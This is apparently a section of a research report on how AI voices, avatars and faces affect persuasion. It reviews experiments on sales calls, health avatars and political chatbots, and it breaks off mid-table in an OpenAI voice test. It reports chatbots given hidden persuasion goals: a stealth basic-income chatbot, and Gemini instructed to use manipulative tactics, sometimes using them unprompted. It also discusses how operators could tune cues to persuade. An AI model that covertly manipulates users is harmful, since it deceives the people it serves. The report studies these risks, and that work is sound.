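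## Experiments that change the speaker and keep the words

Cue effects are hard to measure with human speakers because two actors reading the same script also differ in timing, emphasis and gesture. Computer-generated voices and avatars make it easier to change one feature at a time.

### Male and female AI voices on the telephone

Researchers at Brigham Young University (BYU) had 4,300 people talk by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents used the same prompt, but each was randomly assigned a male or female voice. According to BYU's *The Sound of Persuasion*, the voice's gender made no overall difference to persuasion. However, female voices, but not male ones, were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes.

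Preece's *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* points out that men and women usually differ in how they argue as well as in how they sound, so ordinary conversations can't show which matters. Giving every agent the same prompt keeps the strategy constant, but not the exact words. If people interrupt a female voice more often or ask it different questions, the model will give different replies. The experiment still measures the effect of choosing a female voice, but some of that effect may come from the different replies.

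If half the participants heard each voice, the 95% margin of error on the overall difference was about 0.06 standard deviations. That is precise enough to rule out all but a very small average effect.

In *Gendered Science Communication*, Liu reports a survey experiment with 645 people in which male and female speakers with various voice pitches delivered the same message about climate change. All the speakers were similarly effective at changing beliefs. With that sample, the margin of error for comparing male and female speakers is at least 0.15 standard deviations, so a modest difference is still possible.

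Volume may matter more than a voice's gender or pitch. People who try to persuade with their voices tend to speak louder and vary their volume, which makes them seem more confident but no less sincere. An operator could adjust a synthetic voice in the same way.

### How an average of zero can hide opposite effects

Suppose that an agent argues for a stereotype-breaking position in a share *q* of its conversations. Let *d*₁ be the female voice's advantage over the male voice in those conversations, and *d*₂ its advantage in the rest. The overall difference is

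*q* × *d*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *d*₂.

If *q* is one half, *d*₁ is −3 percentage points and *d*₂ is +3, the overall difference is zero. An operator who used one voice for every topic would persuade the same share of people with either voice. Matching the voice to the topic would raise that share by 1.5 percentage points on average.

The overall difference can also be close to zero without opposite effects. If a fifth of positions break stereotypes and the voices are otherwise equally persuasive, a 3-point penalty for those positions lowers the female voice's average by 0.6 points. BYU's result is compatible with either explanation.

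Opposite effects are harder to detect than an overall effect. With four groups of equal size, the margin of error on the difference between *d*₁ and *d*₂ is twice the margin on the overall difference, so researchers need four times as many people for the same precision.

An experiment with avatars shows what such a result looks like in practice. Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, asked 256 American adults to imagine having dental implant surgery. A realistic male or female avatar then gave them the same aftercare instructions on video. Participants rated how likely they were to follow these instructions on a scale from 1 to 7. The differences below come from unrounded averages:

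| | Female avatar | Male avatar | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male participants | 6.28 | 6.10 | 0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |
| Female participants | 6.37 | 6.69 | −0.33 | −0.66 to 0.00 |

Relative to the male avatar, the female avatar did 0.52 points worse with women than with men. A dentist who looked only at the overall result would conclude that the avatar's gender doesn't matter, because the differences between the avatars for women and for men average only −0.07. The interval for the 0.52-point figure runs from 0.03 to 1.01, so it is weak evidence. The male avatar also wore a jacket and the female avatar a blouse, and Benadof and colleagues acknowledge that the jacket may have given him more authority.

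A voice can also persuade one listener more than another. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* reports that the similarity between an AI voice's timbre and the listener's own affected persuasion even after controlling for gender and pitch. Because every voice resembles those of some listeners and not others, such a cue could be useless on average and still help an operator who chooses a voice for each customer. The same was true of the blended faces in the election experiments.

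### Realistic and cartoon-like avatars

Designers sometimes prefer cartoon-like avatars because of the *uncanny valley*, the idea that people feel uneasy about a figure that looks almost human. Researchers in Germany tested this in early 2024 with four one-minute videos about gene therapy for colour blindness. All four used the same text, but the avatar speaking it was either realistic or stylised, and either male or female. The 491 participants rated the speaker's expertise, integrity and benevolence.

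The realistic avatars scored higher than the stylised ones on all three ratings of trustworthiness, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The published results imply advantages of about 0.2 standard deviations for expertise, 0.3 for integrity and 0.4 for benevolence. Male avatars scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than female ones on expertise, with no detectable advantage on integrity or benevolence. The realistic avatars averaged only 2.9 out of 5 for realism, so more realistic ones might produce a different result. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone believed the claims about gene therapy.

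Benadof and colleagues came closer to measuring persuasion in another experiment on dental instructions, with 650 American adults. A real woman, a realistic avatar or an animated one delivered the same script. Some participants who saw an avatar learned beforehand that AI had generated the video. The table gives each avatar's difference from the real woman on the seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals:

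| Speaker | Likely to follow the instructions | Likely to return to the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic avatar | 0.01 (−0.19 to 0.21) | −0.15 (−0.37 to 0.07) |
| Animated avatar | −0.26 (−0.48 to −0.04) | −0.51 (−0.74 to −0.28) |
| Realistic avatar, disclosed | −0.16 (−0.36 to 0.04) | −0.31 (−0.53 to −0.10) |
| Animated avatar, disclosed | −0.10 (−0.28 to 0.08) | −0.32 (−0.51 to −0.12) |

People were about as willing to follow the instructions when the realistic avatar gave them as when the real woman did, but less willing when the animated avatar did. All groups scored about equally well on a quiz about the instructions, so differences in understanding don't explain the result.

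The animated avatar had a larger effect on whether people would return to the dentist than on whether they would follow the instructions. This is consistent with appearance mattering more for choosing an adviser than for accepting a particular piece of advice. But the instructions also left less room for an effect, since most people intend to look after a fresh surgical wound whoever explains how. The real woman's average was 6.52 out of 7, so no avatar could have scored more than half a point higher.

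Benadof and colleagues conclude that disclosure made people less willing to return to the dentist. But they compared a disclosed avatar with a real person, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. The disclosed realistic avatar scored 0.16 points lower than the undisclosed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The animated avatar scored higher when disclosed.

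### A doctor's avatar and the doctor himself

Hospitals and broadcasters may want an avatar of a particular person, such as a doctor who has no time to record videos. Wang, Wu and Ni (2026), in *The detachment of responsibility*, showed 211 Chinese adults a short video that recommended screening for pancreatic cancer. Each participant saw either a recording of a man or an AI-generated avatar of the same man. He appeared as an oncologist in a white coat or as a video blogger in casual clothes. The researchers told everyone that the man had written the message.

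People who saw the avatar were less inclined to get screened, averaging 5.44 out of 7 compared with 5.80 for the recording. The difference of 0.36 points (95% confidence interval about 0.14 to 0.58) is roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to perceived responsibility. Participants felt the avatar was less answerable for the accuracy and consequences of the message, and this drop was nearly three times as large for the doctor as for the blogger. Ratings of trustworthiness and expertise did not account for the avatar's disadvantage. The explanation makes sense, because a patient can complain about a doctor but not about a doctor's avatar. It is still tentative, because the researchers randomised the speaker and not the feeling of responsibility, so something else about the avatar could have lowered both that feeling and the wish to get screened.

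The avatar's video also carried a notice that AI had generated it, as Chinese rules require, so the notice may have caused some of the effect. The researchers analysed only 211 of the 286 people who enrolled, excluding those who failed checks after watching or finished unusually slowly or quickly. If the avatar made some kinds of people more likely to fail the checks, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

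The white coat came with a medical title and a hospital's name, so this experiment can't show the effect of the coat alone. In *How Do Bias Strategies and Appearance Shape Avatar Preferences?*, Ozono, Schindler and colleagues separated dress from other features by making 12 health avatars that combined three ethnicities, two genders and either a T-shirt or a lab coat. But they had only 67 participants from four countries, too few to learn much about how each nationality responds to each design.

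In another experiment by Ozono and colleagues, 102 people watched humans and avatars recommend eating vegetables before other food, and generally found the humans more trustworthy. Reactions differed between countries, but the Russian speaker was a man while the other three were women, and only 11 participants were German.

### When trust falls and compliance does not

People can trust a speaker less and still be about as willing to follow its advice. In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message that encouraged them to have a mammogram or start psychotherapy. The same text came from either a human professional or a realistic avatar of her, clearly labelled as AI. The women trusted the avatar less (5.08 against 5.73 on a seven-point scale) and found its message slightly less accurate, but they intended to act on the message about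 equally (4.82 for the avatar and 4.72 for the human).

Sartore and Signori suggest that people look past the source when a topic is important to them, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts, but they did not measure how important the women found the topics or include an unimportant one for comparison. They also suggest that their avatar did better than Wang's because they fully disclosed that it was artificial. That is unlikely, because Wang's avatar also carried an AI notice, and Wang and colleagues excluded participants who misidentified the speaker.

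The results are also consistent with trust affecting intention. The 95% confidence interval for the avatar's effect on intention, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.26 to 0.46 points. In the simple chain from appearance to behaviour, this effect is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the change in trust (here −0.65) and *b* is the change in intention per point of trust. The data therefore allow *b* to be as high as 0.4 (−0.65 × 0.4 = −0.26), which would make the link strong enough to be well worth exploiting.

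The average also hides a difference between the topics. The published statistics imply that the avatar's advantage over the human differed by about 0.7 points between mammograms and psychotherapy, so the avatar probably did somewhat better than the human on one topic and somewhat worse on the other.

Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, found a similar gap between trust and giving. They had 344 people chat for three minutes with a chatbot collecting for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot was either optimistic or pessimistic, so its words changed as well as its manner. People trusted the optimistic chatbot more and found it more competent, but did not give significantly more. Out of a virtual €10, they gave it €5.42 on average, compared with €4.82 for the pessimistic one. The interval for the difference runs from about −€0.17 to €1.37, so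 optimism may well have raised donations.

Before the chat, some participants saw a happy or distressing picture of polar bears. Those who saw no picture gave the most, and significantly more than those who saw the distressing one. The pictures did not show the speaker, so the result is not evidence about the effect of faces, but it does show that adding an image can make a message less effective.

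### Trust in AI-altered video

*Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people can trust a speaker less without believing the speaker less. In two experiments with a total of 2,000 Americans, participants watched six short videos of people describing someone they knew, either truthfully or not. Some videos were unaltered, some were retouched and had a virtual background, and others replaced the speaker with an animated Microsoft Teams avatar that the researchers had designed to resemble the speaker. After each video, participants rated the speaker's trustworthiness and judged whether the story was true, and they could earn a bonus for judging correctly.

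In the first experiment, each participant saw only one kind of video, and avatars lowered trust slightly, from 0.51 to 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, participants saw all three kinds, and trust fell from 0.50 for unaltered videos to 0.48 for retouched ones and 0.42 for avatars. A bank that uses an avatar may therefore lose more trust if customers also see its human staff on video.

Participants in the second experiment believed 59.7% of the stories told on unaltered video and 57.7% of those told by avatars. The interval for this difference runs from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 1. Trust fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. If belief had fallen equally far, participants would have believed only about 48% of the avatars' stories. That would be a drop of about 12 percentage points, which is well outside the interval.

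People also reported using different cues when an avatar replaced the speaker's face. When asked what had influenced their judgment of the last video, 42% of those who saw an unaltered speaker mentioned gaze, compared with 17% of those who saw an avatar. Mentions of fluent speech rose from 33% to 52%. Accuracy stayed just above 50% either way, which suggests that the missing facial cues had not helped much.

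The stories were harmless, and participants had no way to check them. People might react differently to an avatar used to get money from them. The avatars were also obviously artificial, so the results may not apply to avatars that pass for people.

### Visible and audible faults

Poor synthesis can make a message less credible. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with an educational video about viruses. In the first, with 333 participants, a ghostly duplicate image over the picture lowered credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7. The second, with 355 participants, tested a weaker ghost image, a slight echo, and a one-second delay in the sound. None of these significantly lowered credibility compared with the original video, but the delay made people like the video less.

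The third experiment, with 365 participants, gave the presenter a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The presenter's credibility fell from 6.18 in the original to 5.64 in the fully synthetic version, or about 0.5 standard deviations. Neither the synthetic face nor the synthetic voice alone had a significant effect. Participants learned the same amount from every version.

Wegmann and colleagues measured credibility by averaging ratings of how accurate, authentic and believable the message was. A fully synthetic video is less authentic even if viewers believe its facts. A 1.6-point fall in the authenticity rating alone would have been enough to produce the whole effect. The synthetic narration also used a different voice, which people may have liked less.

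Faults like these probably matter less now. The researchers made the synthetic face in 2023 with a tool that produced images only 256 pixels wide, and the realistic avatar in the dental experiment already did as well as a real person on intention to follow instructions. Suspicion may be a more lasting problem. In the third experiment, 14% of people who watched the original video thought it had been digitally altered, and another 39% weren't sure. People who suspected an alteration tended to find the message less credible, so better synthesis may not help if viewers come to suspect every video.

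### Evaluations that stop at trust ratings

A company might test its avatar by asking people how much they trust it, because the question is cheap and quick. The following table compares trust with a more direct measure of persuasion in three of the experiments. All differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published results:

| Comparison | Difference in trust | Difference in outcome | 95% interval for outcome |
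|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled avatar vs human professional (Sartore and Signori) | −0.50 | Intention to act: 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.27 |
| Animated avatar vs unaltered video, mixed setting (Navajas Fernández and colleagues) | −0.30 | Belief: −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Optimistic vs pessimistic chatbot (Genç and colleagues) | 0.31 | Donation: 0.17 | −0.05 to 0.38 |

In the first two comparisons, a test that measured only trust would have made the avatar seem much less persuasive, although outcomes differed little or not at all. A regulator relying on such a test might wrongly conclude that a distrusted avatar has little influence.

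Trust ratings can also fail to show an effect. The women in the dental experiment rated the male and female avatars about equally for clarity, usefulness, voice and appearance, but were more willing to follow the male avatar's instructions. In the sustainability experiment described earlier, people rated the avatar and the text chatbot equally, yet the avatar changed more of their choices.

A correlation between ratings and behaviour doesn't show how much changing the ratings would change the behaviour. In the charity experiment, people who rated the chatbot one point higher on competence gave about €1.10 more, allowing for their other ratings. But generous people may think better of anyone who collects for charity. If so, making the chatbot seem one point more competent would raise donations by less than €1.10. Evaluators have to measure beliefs or behaviour directly to find out whether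 a speaker changes them.

Trust ratings still help predict whom people will consult. A customer who distrusts a bank's avatar may accept what it says about an interest rate today but ask for a human next time.

### One or two speakers per condition

Like the sustainability experiment, most of these experiments used one speaker for each condition, so apparent differences between types of speaker could be differences between individuals. Suppose equally realistic avatars vary in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two avatars picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2 × √2, or 0.28 standard deviations, which is as large as the animated avatar's effect on willingness to follow the dental instructions. Navajas Fernández and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using 80 speakers. A later section explains how to design experiments with many faces.

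Cartoon-like avatars did fairly consistently worse, scoring lower in the German, dental and AI-altered video experiments, at least on trust or intention. Realistic avatars matched the human speaker's effect on intentions in two experiments and did worse in one, but never clearly did better. For now, a persuader's main reason to replace a human with an avatar is probably its low cost, which lets them reach many more people.

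The health experiments measured what people intended to do, and the charity experiment used virtual money. It is easy to say yes to a cancer test, but attending one takes time and may be frightening. A speaker who shifts people's stated intentions by a third of a point might have little effect on attendance, although even a small effect could matter in a national screening campaign.

These experiments compared avatars with humans, men with women, and realistic figures with cartoons. None took one realistic avatar, edited its face to look more trustworthy, and measured whether people then believed more of what it said, so none directly tested the example of the bank that tries twenty faces and keeps the best. The methods for editing and animating faces already exist, so researchers could run that experiment now.

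## Field evidence from sales, advertising and campaigns

In field experiments, researchers test messages on people who can hang up, close the app or keep their money. Companies and academics have run several with AI voices, but very few with AI faces.

### Voices in sales calls

*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomised experiments with 123,946 calls that a chatbot made to customers. The researchers varied the voice's apparent age and gender, its emotional tone and the phrasing of the pitch, and found that no voice was the most persuasive in every setting. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a coquettish one. Apparent age made no overall difference, and gender mattered only in combination with tone. These effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city, and whether the call came on a weekday or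 at the weekend. Plain statements worked better than questions and rhetorical phrasings, but this is an effect of wording rather than of an appearance cue.

The five experiments were large enough to detect small differences, with 123,946 calls in total, or about 25,000 each. If 25,000 customers are split evenly between two voices, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.025 standard deviations. Any average effect of voice age in these calls is therefore probably tiny.

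As in BYU's political phone calls, a cue that made no overall difference still mattered in some contexts. An operator may gain more by matching voices to customers and products than by searching for one best voice. The same could be true of faces, since people often disagree about which ones look trustworthy. But a voice is the only appearance cue on the telephone, while an avatar's face competes with its voice and movements.

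Matching voices to contexts also makes it easy for a company to mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose it tries 12 voices in 16 contexts, such as cheap products sold to women in large cities at weekends. With 123,946 calls, each of the 192 combinations gets about 645. If 10% of customers respond, the standard error for each combination is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 645), or about 1.2 percentage points. Even if all 12 voices were equally good, the one with the highest response rate in each context would beat the average by about 1.9 points by chance. To learn whether matching works, the company would have to choose its voices using one set of customers, then compare them with a single default voice on another set.

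### AI callers when the stakes are real

Some field results differ from those of survey experiments. In the British survey experiments, conversations with AI persuaded people more than written messages did. But in *Monologue vs. Dialogue*, a telemarketing experiment with 90,000 people, calls that only delivered a message got an 18.43% higher response rate than calls in which an AI held a conversation. People who haven't asked for a call may not want to talk to an AI, even if the conversation would persuade them. The dialogue system may also have been clumsy.

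Disclosure can also matter more in the field than it did in the survey with captioned portraits. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) tested disclosure in calls to 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform. The drivers' response rate fell by about 11% when the caller revealed that it was a chatbot. A driver who ignores a call gives up at most one job, so the drop may reflect unwillingness to talk to a machine more than disbelief in what it says.

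Repaying a debt is a more costly response. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than humans at getting people to repay overdue consumer loans. Replacing the AI with humans six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans, and were more likely to miss later payments. Human callers can change their words as well as their voices, so the experiment can't show how much of their advantage came from sounding human. In the surveys on health advice, by contrast, realistic avatars sometimes matched humans on stated intentions.

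### AI presenters in live shopping

Online shops in China use computer-generated presenters, or "digital streamers", to sell products on live video. One study compared sales of 328 products at a fashion retailer before and after it introduced them, according to UBC News' *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet* (2025). Human streamers promoted 74 of the products, digital streamers promoted 72, and the other 182 had none. Human streamers raised sales significantly, while digital ones did barely better than no streamer. Liu, Wang and colleagues call this part a quasi-experiment in *AI-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail* (2025). If the retailer gave its human streamers the products it expected to sell well, the comparison would exaggerate their advantage.

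The second part, a randomised field experiment at an online grocer, added human-like features to a basic cartoon-like avatar. Letting it answer viewers' questions in real time raised the number of products sold by 25% and revenue by 86%. A more human voice and appearance also helped, but less. Only the version that answered questions in real time sold as much as human streamers.

The revenue figure calls for some caution, because a 25% rise in products sold and an 86% rise in revenue imply that the average price per product rose by 49% (1.86 / 1.25 = 1.49). It isn't obvious why answering questions would raise the average price, and a few large orders may have contributed. The ranking of the features is more believable than the exact size of their effects, and it suggests that an operator with a mediocre avatar should improve the avatar's conversation before its face.

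*Who Sells Better?* also reports that a realistic digital presenter outsold a cartoon one across several types of product. The realistic presenter had both a highly human face and a highly human voice, so the face may not account for all of the difference in sales.

Nobody seems to have published a field experiment that randomly assigned different realistic faces to the same AI presenter and measured sales.

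### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Even a large effect in a survey may shrink in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured effects in both settings, in the same group of people, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform with web search and a voice mode, but no face, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

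For the next eight weeks, the chatbot in the stealth group had a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It argued against the participant's existing view whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in only a sentence or two. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. During the final survey, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The table gives the movement towards the chatbot's side, with 95% confidence intervals:

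| | Attitudes (standard deviations) | Support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 (17 to 25) |

One reason for the gap is that the chatbot rarely made its hidden arguments. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers increased exposure by adding an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggesting economic topics on the home page.

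Being in the stealth group raised the share of participants who encountered the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. The effect on these additional participants was therefore about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Incomplete exposure explains a factor of two in the gap between the stealth and overt effects, and the remaining factor of five must have another explanation.

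Length is a likely reason for the difference, since the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation and 212 in the overt one. Timing may have contributed too, because the overt group answered the questions immediately afterwards, while others might have last seen a mention weeks earlier. Among participants who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. These participants selected themselves by what they talked about, so the figure is only suggestive.

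The overt result may also be inflated. Participants could easily tell the chatbot was meant to change their minds, and they answered the same questions just before and just after talking to it. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted.

More exposure might not have increased persuasion much. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each would provide. Participants in the top third of predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. Although the approach was restrained, participants in the stealth group found the chatbot more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it, by about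 0.11 standard deviations.

### What the gap means for avatar experiments

Avatar experiments usually ensure that everyone sees the face and hears the message. If such an experiment finds that one face is 0.1 standard deviations more persuasive than another, but only a tenth of that effect remains in ordinary use, the remaining effect would be 0.01 standard deviations. A study would need about 157,000 people per face to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect that small could still be worth money to a bank with millions of customers.

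A tenth is only an illustration, because faces will probably lose less of their effect than hidden political arguments did. An avatar's face is visible whatever the subject, whereas the chatbot could mention basic income only when it fit the conversation. Customers who open a bank's app to ask about savings also raise the relevant topic themselves, which people rarely do with basic income.

However, an avatar's face can have little effect on people who never hear its message. To predict real-world effects, experimenters therefore have to measure how often customers encounter the avatar's claims, for how long, and how soon before they decide. Velez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about text and recommend that evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches users.

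They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could detect it. That safeguard is weaker for appearance, because the transcript may stay the same when an operator swaps one face for another.

### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns now use generated video on a large scale. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

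Campaigns' uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage, such as a handshake, to imitating opponents. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ad by Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the Senate in Texas. It showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. The copied face and voice served as false evidence of what Talarico had said, so any influence they had was not a cue effect.

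Researchers had identified 220 videos by October 11, and more than 70% of them did not disclose their use of AI. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that 30 states require some form of disclaimer. There is no federal requirement.

The true rate of non-disclosure is probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) covers advertisements that its researchers find through disclaimers, news reports and their own viewing, so it may miss realistic videos that carry no disclaimer. The spending totals are therefore probably too low as well.

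These totals measure what campaigns paid to show an advertisement, not whether it persuaded anyone. $1 million spent on a video with one generated handshake adds as much to the total as $1 million spent on a deepfake. The totals also don't show how many people watched closely or whether a conventional version would have worked as well. Reach doesn't measure persuasion either, because a million people can see an advertisement without any of them changing their vote.

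Comparing spending with election results doesn't isolate the effect of advertising, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close race, just as parties run more competent-looking candidates there. Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2025) report that Democrats heavily outspent Republicans on television in autumn 2024 and still lost Senate seats, but they might have done worse without the advertising.

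FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that a growing body of evidence suggests AI-made advertisements could harm the campaigns that pay for them. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to generate a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected even to generating a voice that sounds like a campaign's own candidate. But viewers who dislike an advertisement may still think less of its target.

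### What platforms could learn from their own tests

Shopping and advertising platforms are best placed to measure the effect of a face. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised experiments that a retail platform ran on seven uses of generative AI, including chatbots and product descriptions. The smallest had about 30,000 subjects and the largest up to 13 million. If a platform showed each of two presenters to 6.5 million shoppers and about 2% bought the product, the margin of error on the difference in purchase rates would be about 0.015 percentage points. The platform would probably notice if one face raised the share of buyers from 2% to 2.03%.

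With that many people, a platform could compare hundreds of faces and learn which ones persuade which customers. It could also track returns and complaints to help show whether a face had led people to buy things they didn't want. But the test has to assign faces at random. If the platform's software shows each version to the people it predicts are most likely to click, the audiences will differ, and their purchases may differ for that reason.

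Companies rarely publish such results because they have little reason to. Findings about which faces sell well are commercial secrets, and evidence that a face misleads customers could attract regulators. Even basic facts about online political advertising are hard to obtain. To analyse spending on it, the Brennan Center had to rely on technology companies' voluntary disclosures, which follow no common standard and may be significantly incomplete.

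Researchers can instead build their own platform, but then they have to recruit users. Velez and colleagues emailed invitations to 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. Their experiment could barely distinguish an effect of 0.034 standard deviations from zero, so an experiment of the same size would almost certainly fail to detect a cue effect of 0.01.

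## What current AI persuasion tests measure

Several AI developers test how persuasive or manipulative their models are before release and publish the results. The tests mostly use text, so they can measure how well a model argues, but not whether a face or voice would make the same arguments more persuasive.

### Google DeepMind's chat experiments

Google DeepMind ran the most detailed of these tests on its Gemini 3 Pro model. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people for nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

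Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the American finance experiment, for example, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to turn over information cards that favoured one side. The others had a typed conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the risky fund. The researchers also instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or invent information in the other half.

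Participants then gave their opinion again and chose whether to sign a petition or, for the other topics, consult a financial or health adviser. They also chose what to do with their bonus pay, which they could donate to a campaign group, invest, or exchange for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If 20% of people who read the cards donate, the odds of donating are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. If 30% of people who chat donate, the odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is then 0.43 / 0.25, or about 1.7, and a ratio of 1 would mean that chatting made no difference. The table shows where the researchers detected differences:

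| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | Both kinds of chat beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and manipulative instructions beat plain ones | Chat with plain instructions did worse than the cards |
| Changed sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Only chat with manipulative instructions beat the cards |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Both beat the cards | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
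| Committed bonus money | No detectable difference | Both beat the cards | No detectable difference |

In public policy, the model made people more willing to sign a petition but not detectably more willing to give up part of a $3 bonus. Signing cost them nothing, so the petition result may be weak evidence of whether the model can persuade people to take more demanding political action.

The model seemed most effective in finance and least effective in health, but differences between the cards may partly explain this. The health cards contained supposed reviews from a focus group, and they influenced people more than the cards on other subjects did. If a chat persuades 30% of people, it will look effective when the cards persuade 20%, but not when they also persuade 30%. The researchers would have needed another group that received no message to measure how much either the chat or the cards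 persuaded people.

The investment result is also ambiguous because participants could put their bonus into whatever mix of funds they finally chose, even if they had rejected the model's advice. Some may have invested because a long conversation made them more confident in their own choice.

Outcomes differed between countries on every measure, especially between India and the other two. But these comparisons combined participants who chatted with the AI and those who read the cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to commit money regardless of group, so the differences don't show that the AI influenced them more.

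### Could this design detect the effect of a face?

The effect of a face is probably small, and DeepMind's design would need changes to detect it reliably. A participant who starts out opposed to the model's goal counts as persuaded only if their score crosses 50, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 10 to 49 does not. Evaluators looking for small effects would usually do better to analyse how far each person moved.

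The experiments would also need more people. If participants were split equally among the three subject areas, each area had about 1,100 people per condition. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 4 percentage points. The margin was wider for the belief measures, because each used only participants with a particular starting opinion. An experiment of this size would probably miss the effect of a face that persuaded an extra 1% of customers.

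### Manipulative tactics and their success

Akbulut and colleagues measured *propensity*, how often a system attempts a kind of influence, separately from *efficacy*, how much people change as a result. They used another language model to check the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of responses from the model without them.

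Instructing the model to use manipulative tactics made manipulative responses 3.4 times as common but had no detectable effect on any outcome in the public policy experiments. A developer that counted only manipulative responses would have expected a large difference in outcomes. The model also sometimes used these tactics without being instructed to, which a developer would have missed by measuring only opinions.

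Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other groups. But the researchers did not assign tactics at random. The model may have appealed to fear mostly when a participant was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

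Other researchers measure only propensity, meaning whether a model will try to persuade someone. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested this on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Such a test can show that a model lacks safeguards, but not whether its arguments would convince anyone.

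All eight of DeepMind's tactics consist of words. If the bank's two avatars gave the same speech, this method would give them the same propensity score, even if the bank had picked one because it looked honest.

### Inputs and outputs

The DeepMind experiments used only text, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest future research could examine audio and video. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announces that Google DeepMind will next investigate how "audio, video, and image inputs" and models' ability to act as agents affect manipulation.

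Appearance cues can be inputs to a model or outputs from it. A model with access to a customer's camera might detect a frown and change its argument, while still replying in text. A model might also generate an avatar's face, whose effect depends on how the customer reacts to it. DeepMind could study both inputs and outputs, but an experiment on inputs alone would not measure the effect of the avatar's face.

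### OpenAI's voice test

OpenAI ran a rare test of a modality other than text in 2024. As OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes, more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race either listened to a political audio clip or had a spoken conversation. The speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI measured the effect on which party people said they would prefer, and asked again a week later:

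| | Immediate effect | Effect one week later |
|---|---|---|
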